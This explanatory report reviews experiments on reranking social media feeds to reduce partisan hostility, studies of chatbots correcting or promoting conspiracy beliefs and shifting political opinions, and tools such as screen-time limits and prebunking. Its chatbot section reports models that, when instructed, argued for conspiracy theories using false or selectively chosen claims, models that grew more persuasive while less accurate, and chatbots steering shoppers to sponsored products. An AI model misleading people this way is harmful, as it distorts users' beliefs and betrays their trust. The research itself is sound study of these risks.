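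The extension changed nothing for the first three days. For the next seven, it pushed hostile posts far down the feeds of one random group and inserted extra ones into the feeds of another. Each group had its own control group. The day after the experiment ended, people who had seen fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who had seen more felt 2.48 degrees colder. Both estimates are imprecise, with plausible ranges of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the first and 0.17 to 4.79 for the second.

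Participants viewed 158 posts a day on average, so the published percentages imply that one group saw roughly 15 fewer hostile posts a day and the other saw roughly four more. The similar shifts in the two groups might mean that adding a hostile post has a larger effect than removing one, but the ranges are so wide that the similarity could easily be a coincidence.

Short surveys inside the feed showed an immediate effect on mood. On a 100-point scale, people who saw fewer hostile posts rated their anger about 5 points lower and their sadness nearly 4 points lower. These differences had disappeared by the final survey, which asked about the whole week. About 74% of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

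The experiment is good evidence that hostile posts affect how people feel about their opponents. It may also explain why switching between ranked and chronological feeds didn't change those feelings on Facebook, Instagram or X: switching feeds changes many things at once, whereas Piccardi and colleagues changed only people's exposure to hostile posts. But they didn't follow participants beyond the day after the experiment, so nobody knows how long the warmer feelings lasted.

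The commercial cost is less clear. The 2024 version reports no significant change in time on X, likes or reposts. But according to ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart*, which covers the *Science* article, people shown fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and saw and liked fewer posts overall.

### Five rankings on three platforms

Stray and colleagues ran a much larger and longer experiment. They held a contest for ranking methods, had a panel of academics judge the entries, and tested three of the winners alongside two rankings they chose themselves.

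Their own two rankings used Perspective. *Uprank Bridging* reordered posts and comments by their constructive qualities alone, while *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* used the full formula above. In the pool example, suppose the angry video scores 0.3 for constructive qualities because it tells a personal story, and the repair notice scores 0.1. *Uprank Bridging* would place the video above the notice. The full formula also subtracts the video's manipulative and toxic qualities, which moves it to the bottom.

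The contest winners also brought in new posts. *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced the most political fifth of a feed with posts that defied political expectations, such as one about Texas producing more solar energy than California. *Diverse Approval* replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both average Republicans and average Democrats would find valuable. *Add News* filled up to 15% of a person's daily feed with posts from 95 reliable outlets, matched to the topics already there.

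More than 250,000 people began the screening survey, and 17,095 installed the browser extension. The final sample was the 9,386 people who kept it for at least a week and completed the first survey. Each ranking had about 1,400 users, and the control group had about 2,700. The extension changed their feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit, but only on computers.

The study ran for six months, from September 2024 to February 2025, but participants had used the new rankings for less time than that when they were surveyed. The Perspective rankings began on 6 September and the contest rankings in early October, or later on Facebook. About 60% of the follow-up answers came from a survey just before the November election, when people with the contest rankings had used them for about a month. By the final survey in January, nobody had used a new ranking for more than four and a half months.

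Across all five rankings, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, with a plausible range of about 0.004 to 0.05. The measure combines how warmly people feel towards each party with how comfortable they are having friends from each. The gap in warmth alone fell by about 1.5 degrees, from an average of around 40, but that estimate is weaker because its 95% range just includes zero.

The 1.5 degrees and the 2.1 that Piccardi and colleagues found measure different things, although Stray and colleagues describe them as similar. Piccardi and colleagues measured warmth towards the other party. The larger study measured the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other. About half of the narrowing came from people feeling cooler towards their own party, so the comparable figure is probably closer to 0.7 degrees. Neither the cooling towards their own party nor the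 warming towards the other is statistically significant by itself.

The next table gives the results for each ranking. An asterisk marks an effect distinguishable from zero at the 5% level. A negative figure is an improvement for polarisation, but for experience it means that people reported worse experiences on the platforms.

| Ranking | Polarisation (standard deviations) | Experience (standard deviations) | Facebook (minutes a day) | X (minutes a day) | Reddit (minutes a day) |
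|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| All five, as published | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | +0.32* | −0.20* |

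All five rankings reduced polarisation in the sample, so the overall result is unlikely to depend on one lucky design. But the differences between the rankings could be due to chance. The formula that also penalised toxic posts did better than the one that only rewarded constructive ones, which suggests, but doesn't establish, that removing outrage matters more than promoting kindness.

*Diverse Approval* is the closest of the five to bridging as most people describe it, and it had the smallest effect on polarisation. It relied on a language model to predict what the two sides would like, and Stray and colleagues did not systematically check those predictions. Its result is therefore weak evidence about bridging that uses real reactions.

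### More time on X, less on Facebook

The published "all five" results for time spent on Facebook, X and Reddit match the combined results for the two Perspective rankings to within a thousandth of a minute, although the other three rankings had quite different effects. The paper doesn't explain this. A simple average of the five rankings gives a fall of 0.29 minutes on Facebook, a rise of 0.13 on X and a fall of 0.12 on Reddit. These changes are in the same directions as the published ones, but the often-quoted rise of 0.32 minutes on X may describe only two of the rankings.

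These changes look tiny because people used the three sites for only about eight and a half minutes a day on their computers. In percentage terms, people spent 7% less time on Facebook, 11% less on Reddit and 11% more on X with the two Perspective rankings. Total time across the three sites fell by about 2%, which could be chance. *Diverse Approval* cut time on X by about 17%.

Stray and colleagues conclude that platforms can't assume their current ranking is the best possible compromise between profit and social good. The rise on X supports this conclusion, though they don't know why it happened. Facebook is a harder case, because a company that tests small changes on millions of users would notice a 7% loss. A platform could probably reduce the loss by tuning a new ranking to its own users, which outside researchers had little chance to do. The study measured time and reactions rather than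 advertising income, so the financial cost is unknown.

Less time on a feed isn't necessarily bad for the user. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, engagement falls when a feed stops serving items that keep people scrolling after they have had enough. If that had happened here, people should have reported better experiences on the platforms, but they reported slightly worse ones. The survey asked whether they had made meaningful connections, learned anything useful, been upset by something or seen content that was bad for the world. *Add News* and *Challenging Stereotypes* account for most of the decline. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be depressing and that posts that contradict people's preconceptions can be unpleasant.

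Users responded better to a different redesign, which reduced the influence of the accounts that engagement ranking usually amplifies. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) describes an experiment in which William Brady and his colleagues gave each of 2,000 Bluesky users this feed, a chronological feed or an engagement-ranked feed for eight weeks around the 2024 election. People with the redesigned feed saw fewer toxic and political posts than people with the engagement-ranked feed, and said they enjoyed Bluesky more.

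But people's enjoyment of a feed in a paid study is weak evidence that they would keep using the platform. Under the plan that *Nature*'s referees reviewed, the researchers would recruit people to open new, anonymous accounts and require them to log in at least twice a day. These users would have no friends on the platform to miss and, unlike ordinary users, couldn't gradually stop logging in if the feed was dull.

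### Less hostility without better knowledge

The experiments on X and across the three platforms suggest that changing which political posts people see can make them slightly less hostile, and at least on X this need not reduce the time they spend there. Stray and colleagues also found a small rise in trust in other people, of 1.7 points out of 100, but no detectable change in well-being, empathy with the other side or support for political violence.

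Knowledge of the news didn't measurably improve either. Each survey showed participants five recent headlines, some of which the researchers had altered to make them false, and asked which were true. Across the five rankings, scores fell by a statistically insignificant 0.02 standard deviations, and the data make an improvement of more than about 0.07 unlikely. Even *Add News*, which was designed to increase knowledge, produced no gain. Scores fell by 0.15 standard deviations among participants who weren't Democrats, but this was one of many subgroup comparisons, some of which will look significant by chance.

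A quiz on five headlines is a crude test of what someone knows, and people can learn about an assassination attempt or a Supreme Court ruling outside their feeds. The quiz also didn't cover false stories that participants had seen on the three platforms. So the result is stronger evidence against a broad improvement in news knowledge than against an effect on particular false beliefs.

There is little reason to expect most of these rankings to make beliefs more accurate, because they score tone, surprise or likely approval. Suppose the maker of the developer video records a gentler version. She talks about teaching her daughter to swim, says she understands how hard the council's job is, and wonders sadly whether someone has already promised the land to a developer. This version could score very well for compassion, respect and personal stories, but the claim about the developer would be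 no truer. If the council really were selling the land in secret, a resident who furiously posted the proof could lose points for moral outrage.

To promote accuracy, a platform has to reward it separately from engagement, for instance by favouring sources with good records or posts that prove accurate when checked. *Add News* added posts from reliable sources but did not remove misleading posts.

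### Would full adoption have larger effects?

*It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, from the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, gives three reasons to expect a bigger effect if a platform adopted one of these rankings for everyone. The ranking would also apply on phones, where most social media use happens. Less polarised users would share less polarising material. Creators would change what they make to do well under the new ranking.

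The argument about phones is sound, but the possible increase is limited. Participants had to do at least 30% of their social media use on a computer, by their own estimate. If the effect grows in proportion to the share of use that the ranking covers, extending the ranking to phones would multiply the effect by 3.3 for someone at that minimum, to about 0.09 standard deviations or 5 degrees. The increase would be smaller for anyone who used a computer more, so this is close to the most that phones could add.

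The evidence for the effect on other users is weaker. Stray and colleagues cite the earlier study of outrage on Twitter by Brady and others, which shows that people respond to likes and retweets. That finding fits the argument about creators better than the claim that less polarised people share less polarising posts.

Creators could have the largest effect, for better or worse. After Facebook changed its ranking formula in 2018, a Polish party's social media team reported making its posts more negative. Under a different formula, the party might have made its posts more constructive, or it might have learned to make the same attacks in a compassionate tone.

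The study can't support the further claim in the team's post that the effects of a changed ranking are "permanent, and potentially compounding". Nobody measured polarisation after people stopped using the extension, or after they had used it for more than a few months. The team is right, though, that a ranking has an advantage over one-off efforts such as showing people a video. Those efforts reduce polarisation by 5.4 points on average, but the effects fade, while a ranking can keep affecting everyone who uses the platform.

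To test full adoption, a platform would have to change the feeds of whole communities at once, so that creators and their audiences could respond to each other. For example, it could introduce the ranking in randomly chosen regions and compare them with the rest. Outsiders can't do this with a browser extension. Recruiting people for the existing study cost more than $400,000, and the researchers say it saturated the American market research industry for a few weeks.

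### Who chooses the values?

Every ranking favours some values, including X's current ranking, whose weights the company sets. But the problem is more serious when a ranking demotes posts for their political attitudes. The eight attitudes that Piccardi and colleagues looked for include opposition to bipartisanship, which is reasonable when the parties are about to agree on something bad. Requiring a post to express at least four of the eight makes it much less likely to be demoted for opposing bipartisanship alone.

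Lower polarisation isn't always an improvement either. Stray and colleagues' measure falls if people like their own party less, even if they feel no better about the other one. Some people would welcome that, while others would call it an attempt to weaken political commitment. Stray and colleagues say they want to make conflict constructive rather than eliminate it. They had academics from several fields judge the contest, but a panel of American academics isn't representative of the people whose feeds would change.

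A feed labelled "representative" can still favour some kinds of content. Brady told Kellogg Insight that his team's "representative" feed involved no "top-down decision about content itself". But the referees' reports on Brady's *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026) describe a plan to demote toxic posts as well as very frequent posters, and to draw at least a quarter of political content from the other side. One referee said that "depolarizing" might be a more accurate description, and that a truly representative feed could be the most polarising of the three feeds. These comments concern the plan, which the researchers may have changed before the experiment.

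The most obvious answer is to let users choose how their feeds are ranked. Michael Bernstein, senior author on the *Science* study, told ScienceBlog that its method gives researchers and end users a power that only platforms had. Someone who wants to see fewer hostile posts can then do so without deciding for anyone else. But the platform still chooses what everybody else sees by default, and people who enjoy hostility are the least likely to ask for less of it.

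### Errors, gaming and incentives

Software that scores posts makes mistakes, and some of them are systematic. Stray and colleagues dropped a Perspective rating for "nuance" because it mostly measured comment length. They also dropped ratings for profanity and flirtation, which flagged too many constructive posts. The model that picked out political posts for *Diverse Approval* was right 89% of the time, but that figure is inflated by the many non-political posts that are easy to dismiss. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged posts that are political with the share of political posts the model catches, was only 0.73 out of 1.

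The scores also depended on text, so the extension did not move photographs and videos without captions, though it could sometimes use an automatic description instead. Dana's feed is mostly short videos, so ranking it would need a model that understands speech, pictures and tone of voice. Current models can do much of this, but the experiments did not test how well it works in a ranking.

Once creators know that a platform rewards curiosity and compassion, they will try to sound curious and compassionate. None of the experiments could detect this, because creators were still writing for the ordinary rankings. A producer could use a language model to write a thousand drafts of the developer story and publish the one Perspective rated highest. The rating would then reflect the producer's effort more than the qualities of the post.

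Facebook's 2018 ranking change shows how a well-meant signal can fail. The new ranking rewarded comments and reactions, and Facebook announced it in a post called "Bringing People Closer Together". But *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* points out that posts about political opponents were especially likely to get those responses, particularly the "angry" reaction.

A bridging score based on real reactions should be harder to game than a text score, since a creator has to win over people on both sides rather than imitate a style. Someone could still use fake accounts to pose as members of the other side, so a platform would need to use reactions from accounts with long and varied histories. It would also need enough people from both sides to see each post before ranking it, which is easy for a national story but difficult for one about a town's swimming pool.

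Companies have little reason to take all this on for a degree or two more warmth, which doesn't appear in their accounts. They might do it if hostile feeds were driving away users or advertisers, or if a law required it. Rather than wait for the large platforms, some members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team are building GreenEarth, open-source software that would let people on Bluesky and related apps use such rankings or design their own. GreenEarth could show whether people want these feeds without being paid to take part. But because its users will have chosen the feeds, it won't show how the same rankings would affect people who hadn't.

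## Do conversations with AI move people towards accurate beliefs?

Reordering feeds has not made people measurably better informed. A chatbot, unlike a feed ranking, can answer people's questions. If Dana thinks the council closed the pool to sell the land, and her evidence is that councillors met a developer in March, a chatbot can look up the minutes and tell her what the meeting was about. Some writers hope that millions of such answers will bring people's beliefs closer to the evidence and to one another.

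### The optimistic thesis

In his essay "How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion" (3 March 2026), the philosopher Dan Williams argues that language models are returning to experts some of the influence that social media took from them. According to the news site Hvylya, he builds on the journalist Dylan Matthews, who calls language models "epistemically converging" because they bring people's views of reality closer together.

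Williams compares chatbots to the "intelligence bureaus" that the journalist Walter Lippmann proposed a century ago to gather facts and explain them to citizens. Chatbots can also explain things patiently and without condescension. Roper's *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* quotes his commercial argument that AI companies hope to profit by selling expert-level intelligence to everyone. Partisan or false answers would undermine that product and could bring lawsuits. Williams calls his thesis highly speculative.

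Later that month, Burn-Murdoch attempted to test it in the *Financial Times*. The article, *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, reported that the main chatbots all nudge people away from extreme positions and towards the views of experts. Grok steered conversations towards the centre-right, and GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek towards the centre-left. The chatbots almost never agreed that elections were rigged or that vaccines cause autism, whereas people who post on social media hold such beliefs more often than the general population.

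### What the analysis measured

Burn-Murdoch's analysis used simulated users, not members of the public. It drew on the Cooperative Election Study, an American survey, according to *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026), a post on the blog Language Log. James Rosen-Birch, a critic writing in UnHerd (2026), says Burn-Murdoch had language models play users who discussed politics with each chatbot, and gave half of these users political beliefs taken from the survey. By Rosen-Birch's account, Burn-Murdoch then estimated each user's final position by giving 80% of the weight to their original view and 20% to the chatbot's answer.

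Suppose 0 is the far left, 100 is the far right, and a chatbot answers everyone at 45. If each user's new view is 80% their old view and 20% the chatbot's answer, a user at 90 moves to 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 45 = 81, and a user at 10 moves to 17. The gap between them falls from 80 points to 64. The formula guarantees that anyone who hears an answer more moderate than their own view becomes more moderate. The analysis therefore shows what chatbots say, but assumes that their answers influence people.

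Rosen-Birch objects that the 20% weight has no proper basis. Burn-Murdoch took it from a study in *Science* that used models to try to persuade people, while an ordinary chatbot is usually just answering a question. Rosen-Birch also accuses him of ignoring sycophancy, which is unfair, because Burn-Murdoch says his result holds even when the chatbot has information about the user's politics. Sycophancy would weaken the convergence without necessarily reversing it. If the chatbot gave the first user an answer at 70 and the second an answer at 30, the formula would still narrow the gap to 72.

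Experiments with real users support the more modest claim that chatbots inform people about as well as search engines do. Around the 2024 British election, about one in eight voters used chatbots to find answers. The UK AI Security Institute found that people who looked up political issues with a chatbot learned about as much as people who used a search engine.

A survey of about 2,000 people in 70 countries seems to suggest that conversations with AI don't move people towards accurate beliefs. *Designed to Agree* reports that these conversations were nearly three times less likely than social media to make people doubt their beliefs. That is a problem if the beliefs are false, but social media can also make people doubt true ones.

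### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The best-known evidence that a chatbot can correct a firmly held belief comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed, explained their evidence for it, and rated their belief from 0 to 100. GPT-4 Turbo then tried to change their minds by answering that evidence in a three-round chat that took about eight minutes. A control group chatted with the model about something unrelated. Participants knew they were talking to an AI.

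People's belief in their theory fell by about a fifth of its original level. The drop was 16.8 points larger than in the control group in the first study and 12.3 points larger in the second. In the first study, 27% of those who discussed their theory ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. Nearly three-quarters of those who discussed their theory still leaned towards it or were undecided. Belief fell by about 6 points even among people who rated the theory as extremely important to their view of the world.

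The effect lasted unusually well, with no significant fading when Costello and his co-authors contacted the first study's participants again after ten days and after two months. Even if everyone who dropped out had gone back to their original belief, the effect would still be 12.7 points. Belief in conspiracy theories that the chatbot had not discussed also fell, by about 3 points. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims as true and none as false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

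In September 2026 Costello, Pennycook and Rand published corrected data for the study. The main analyses now cover 2,044 believers instead of the 2,190 in the original abstract, but the reduction is still about 20% and still lasts two months.

A chatbot has an advantage with old conspiracy theories, because people have spent decades collecting the evidence against them. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tried the method when much less was known, within days of the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the September 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. Participants' belief in their own theories fell by about 7 points compared with an unrelated chat, roughly half the earlier effect.

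Few facts about the Trump gunman were available, so the model relied less on evidence and more on questions and advice to wait for information and look for credible sources. The conversations made people less suspicious of a plot without making them significantly more confident in the official account. That shift seems sensible when nobody knows much, but the lack of facts also means that no one could yet score these beliefs for accuracy.

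The effects on beliefs about later events were mixed. When police found a second gunman near Trump two months afterwards, people who had discussed the first attack with the model had about half the odds of believing that only a select few would ever know the truth. But the conversations about Kirk had no detectable effect on suspicions about an attack on a church in Michigan a few weeks later.

### The same method in reverse

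A chatbot that can lower belief in a false theory with about eight minutes of argument might raise it just as easily. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans, each of whom named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model was then randomly assigned to argue for or against that theory. Fact-checks classed about 91% of the theories as false. The table shows the average change in belief on a 100-point scale and the share of the model's claims that were false when it argued for the theory.

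| Model | Argued for the theory | Argued against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 27% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |

Unless the model had to stick to the truth, a false story could capture people about as well as an accurate one could inform them. In the first study, people rated the misleading version as more informative and more collaborative than the version that argued against the theory.

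Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut its power to mislead by about two-thirds. Some of that drop came from conversations in which the model gathered accurate facts and then argued against the theory it was meant to support. In the other conversations, it still raised belief in the theory, mostly by choosing true facts and leaving out their context, much like the selective chatbot that Chandra and colleagues simulated.

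When the researchers told a fourth recent model, GPT-5.2, to promote a theory, it usually argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14 points. All these models now have successors, so the ranking is out of date, but the contrast shows that a company can build a capable model that resists such instructions, and that others had not done so.

Some of the results are encouraging. Arguments against a theory were more likely than arguments for it to cause large changes in belief. In the first study, they moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, compared with 7% for arguments in favour. When the researchers told misled participants that the chatbot had lied and had another chatbot correct the false claims, belief in the theory fell below its starting level. Outside an experiment, though, people are unlikely to get such a correction straight after a chatbot misleads them.

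People were also more careful about what they would say in public. The share willing to post in support of a theory fell by 24 percentage points after they heard arguments against it. It rose by no more than 9 points with any model after they heard arguments in favour, and none of the increases was statistically significant. The posts were hypothetical, but if real users behave the same way, false beliefs that a chatbot creates may spread less than corrections do.

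### More persuasive and less accurate

The people in those experiments were unsure about a theory or already believed one. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied ordinary political opinions on a much larger scale. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 issues with one of 19 models. The figures here come from the version the researchers released in July 2025, before *Science* published the study that December.

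On average, the models moved people's agreement with a statement by 9.4 points out of 100. What mattered most was how developers had trained and instructed them:

| Change | Extra persuasion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Newer rather than older version of GPT-4o | 3.5 |
| Training aimed at persuasion, in open models | 2.3 |
| Instructing the model to focus on information | 2.3 |
| Ten times the computing power in training | 1.6 |
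| Giving the model details about the user | 0.4 |

Personal details had only a small effect, which somewhat eases the worry Klincewicz and colleagues had about targeted AI propaganda. Information worked better than storytelling or appeals to moral values. Across all conditions, models tended to be more persuasive when they made more checkable claims.

But many of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The newer GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the older one, but the share of its claims rated accurate by fact-checks was 12.5 percentage points lower. Instructing the newer model to focus on information reduced that share from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive combinations of model and instructions, a conversation contained 22 checkable claims on average, of which 30%, or between six and seven, were inaccurate. The average conversation contained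 5.6 checkable claims, of which 16%, or about one, were inaccurate.

The persuasion doesn't seem to have come from the errors. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it produced more false claims but was no more persuasive. A more likely explanation is that a model that has to supply many facts runs out of accurate ones. If so, a developer could remove many of the errors without making the model much less persuasive. The experiments on conspiracy theories fit this, since GPT-4o was about as good at debunking when it had to be accurate.

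*Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, from Scimex, reports that chatbots told to be truthful still sometimes gave voters inaccurate facts in experiments around the 2024 American election. *AI chatbots can persuade voters to change their minds* (2025), a commentary in *Nature*, adds that this happened especially when the chatbots supported right-wing positions. Two voters could get answers that are equally persuasive but not equally accurate.

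Political opinions also drifted back further than conspiracy beliefs had. But a month after a conversation of about nine minutes with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of its effect still remained.

### Facts or patience?

Facts alone can't explain why these conversations work. In the experiments on the Trump and Kirk attacks, the conversation lowered belief by 7 points compared with an unrelated chat, while reading a list of what was known lowered it by only about one. A chatbot can respond to a person's particular worry, such as Dana's about the minutes of the March meeting, while a list gives everyone the same facts.

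AI's speed probably also helps it persuade people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) describes four experiments in which people chatted with an AI or a skilled human persuader without being told which. The humans had to compose their messages during the conversation and couldn't paste in text, and no human can research and type as fast as a model.

A chatbot's patience seems to affect people's feelings more than their views on the issue. Hruschka and Appel (2026) found that arguing with a chatbot made people's opinions less polarised. If the chatbot also listened actively and took their views seriously, they felt warmer towards human opponents and became more willing to talk to them. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) also reports reduced polarisation in two American trials. But a shift towards the middle makes opinions more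 accurate only if the truth lies there.

Tailoring arguments to a person's values seems to add little. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, had chatbots discuss the 2020 election with 1,802 Republicans who believed it was fraudulent. Conversations focused on information and those focused on values both reduced that belief, with no significant difference between them. In summary, people respond to relevant facts that address their own reasons, which is a good way to form beliefs if the facts are true.

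### Would users notice if the facts were false?

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether conversations with AI move people towards accurate beliefs. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant that was always right, right half the time or always wrong. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without this feedback, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that was always right.

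The questions were chosen to be difficult, and the first experiment had only 123 students, so the exact rates won't carry over to politics. But people rarely learn the right answer to a political question as quickly as participants who got feedback did.

This weakens Williams's commercial argument. As with flattery, competition can't do much about errors that customers can't check, and a company that sells advertising may have its own reasons to steer customers. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), shoppers chose sponsored products 27% of the time when a chatbot only listed them first, and 56% of the time when it actively promoted them, even though the products carried a "Sponsored" label.

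Current incentives often favour accuracy, which may be why the chatbots Burn-Murdoch studied rarely endorsed conspiracy theories. But incentives can change faster than people's trust does. Someone who has had two years of good answers from a chatbot has little reason to test it again after an update, and the two versions of GPT-4o show how much an update can change.

### Who starts these conversations?

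Almost everyone in these experiments was paid to talk to a chatbot, and the researchers told the chatbot what to argue. Outside the laboratory, someone who believes in a conspiracy has to choose to discuss it, and the chatbot may have no instruction to disagree. If a conversation lowers belief by 12 points but only one believer in twenty has one, average belief among believers falls by 0.6 points. Dana is also more likely to ask who is buying the pool's land than whether her theory is wrong, and a chatbot that accepts her premise won't correct her.

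*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) argues that lasting, large-scale changes of opinion will remain difficult because most people will go on consuming little political news, even if they use AI for everything else. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the same doubt about their own results, since the long, information-filled conversations that changed opinions most may be the hardest to get people to have. But their participants averaged seven turns when two were enough to get paid, which suggests that some people don't find such conversations a chore.

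The 2024 conversations worked better on people who trusted AI and public institutions more, but many of the people who most need a correction trust neither. One way to reach them is with a chatbot that presents several viewpoints. PsyPost reports that people who distrust the mainstream media found such a chatbot refreshingly balanced. But one of its creators warns that on a topic like climate change, this can make a fringe view look as credible as the scientific consensus.

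### Many people, few models

People who consult chatbots mostly use the same few, so they are likely to share the same errors. The models' answers can also leave out what only a few people know. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* compares these models to markets and bureaucracies, which condense many people's knowledge into useful but incomplete summaries. For example, a buyer can infer from the price of filters that they have become scarce, but not why. The town's plumber may know that the manufacturer has a backlog, but if she has never written this down and her neighbours ask a chatbot instead of her, the information won't reach the discussion.

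Experts can be biased, or wrong in the same way, and a chatbot that repeats them will hide the disagreement that might have exposed the mistake. The optimistic thesis has to account for this drawback of convergence. Even so, most people asking about vaccines or rigged elections are better off with the expert consensus than with what their feed would have shown them. The drawback is greatest on local, new or unsettled questions, where a chatbot has little expertise to draw on.

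Ownership adds a different risk, because a few companies can change what these models tell everyone. Roper objects that chatbots would replace media owners with technology owners who have even less interest in challenging the powerful. According to GeekWire, University of Washington researchers found that politically biased chatbots could shift the views of both Democrats and Republicans, so a slant can influence people who don't share it. Newspaper readers can usually tell which way a paper leans, partly because they all see the same front page. A small, consistent slant is much harder to spot in a chatbot, because its answers are private and differ from user to user.

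Detecting a slant requires a definition of neutrality. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) proposes that as many people as possible on each side of a controversy should approve of how fairly an answer includes their perspective. The percentage who approve should also be the same on both sides. By this test, an answer about the pool that satisfies 60% of the council's supporters and 60% of its critics is better than one that satisfies 80% of supporters and 40% of critics.

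Unlike a check of individual claims, the test would catch a chatbot that selected true facts to favour one side. But equal approval is a standard of fairness that can conflict with accuracy. If the repair invoice proves that the filter was cracked, the critics may disapprove of an answer that says so plainly and approve of one that leaves the matter open.

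## What can readers do, and which tools help them?

A reader can limit or leave an app, take a short lesson in how manipulation works, or use software that checks and filters posts. These defences don't depend on a company changing its feed, or on somebody raising a false belief so that a chatbot can correct it.

### Limits, breaks and short lessons

Time limits work best when they are hard to ignore. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, people who could set such limits used their apps for 22 fewer minutes a day. *SwitchTube* (2026) points out that people can easily dismiss the limits in Apple's built-in Screen Time. Earlier studies generally found that stricter tools cut screen time more, but people often find these tools frustrating, according to a review cited in *Before You Scroll Again* (2026).

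A short delay is a milder alternative. An app called one sec makes people wait briefly when they open a distracting app and offers to close it again. *Before You Scroll Again* cites a field experiment with 280 people in which one sec cut openings by 57% over six weeks. Time spent may have fallen by less, because someone who opens Instagram half as often may stay longer on each visit.

Mid-session reminders seem to help less. *Promoting Self-Regulated Social Media Use on Smartphones With a Mobile Intervention App* describes a three-week randomised trial of Wellspent, an app that fills the screen with a reminder once a session passes a limit the user has chosen. About a third of the reminders led people to stop within a minute. Problematic use, the main outcome, fell slightly more among app users than in the control group, but the difference just missed statistical significance. With only 70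 participants, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit.

The effects can fade quickly. Smartwatch prompts reduced screen time at first, but their effect weakened over the following two weeks. In *Causal effects of social media use*, a limit of 30 minutes a day cut average use from 84 minutes to 20, but use returned to 80 once the limit ended. The control group's use had meanwhile risen to 103 minutes, so part of the benefit may have lasted, but keeping all of it probably requires leaving the limit on.

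Leaving a platform for a few weeks has been more thoroughly tested, with mixed results. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) paid a random group of Americans to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. The group gained about an hour a day, their well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations and their political views became less polarised, but they also knew less about the news. Several weeks after the experiment, they were still using Facebook about 22% less than the control group.

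A much larger experiment before the 2020 election found smaller benefits. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025) compared people who deactivated their accounts for six weeks with people who did so for one. The longer break improved emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook users and 0.04 for Instagram users. In a companion paper, effects on polarisation were close to zero.

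Most trials of quitting social media last only one to three weeks, according to *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (2026). They measure the effect of stopping after years of use, which may differ greatly from the effect of never having joined, because a short break can't undo a habit or a friendship that formed over ten years.

Prebunking teaches people to recognise manipulation before they meet it. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) tested short videos about techniques such as scapegoating and false choices between two options. When some ran as YouTube adverts, viewers did about 5 percentage points better than a control group on a single question about the technique. Most answered within a day. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term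 resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) found that the effects of texts and videos can last a month, that those of games fade faster, and that reminders helped people retain the lesson.

Five points is a small gain, but an advert can reach millions of people cheaply. The greater weakness is that spotting a technique doesn't show whether the claim is true. The video about the closed swimming pool scapegoats the developer, and a viewer who notices this has good reason to look for evidence. But viewers who learn to distrust everything emotional would also reject true stories.

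### Why people stay when they would rather not

How much people lose by leaving social media depends partly on what other people do. In a month-long British government trial, teenagers in 309 households had a 15-minute daily limit on each app, an overnight curfew or no social media apps at all. According to EMARKETER's *Teen social media restrictions improved health despite social tradeoffs*, all three groups reported better sleep, mood and concentration, but many participants felt disconnected from their friends. The trial is weak evidence of the benefits because every household had some restriction and the results are self-reported. However, the feeling of disconnection is consistent with the results of a stronger experiment.

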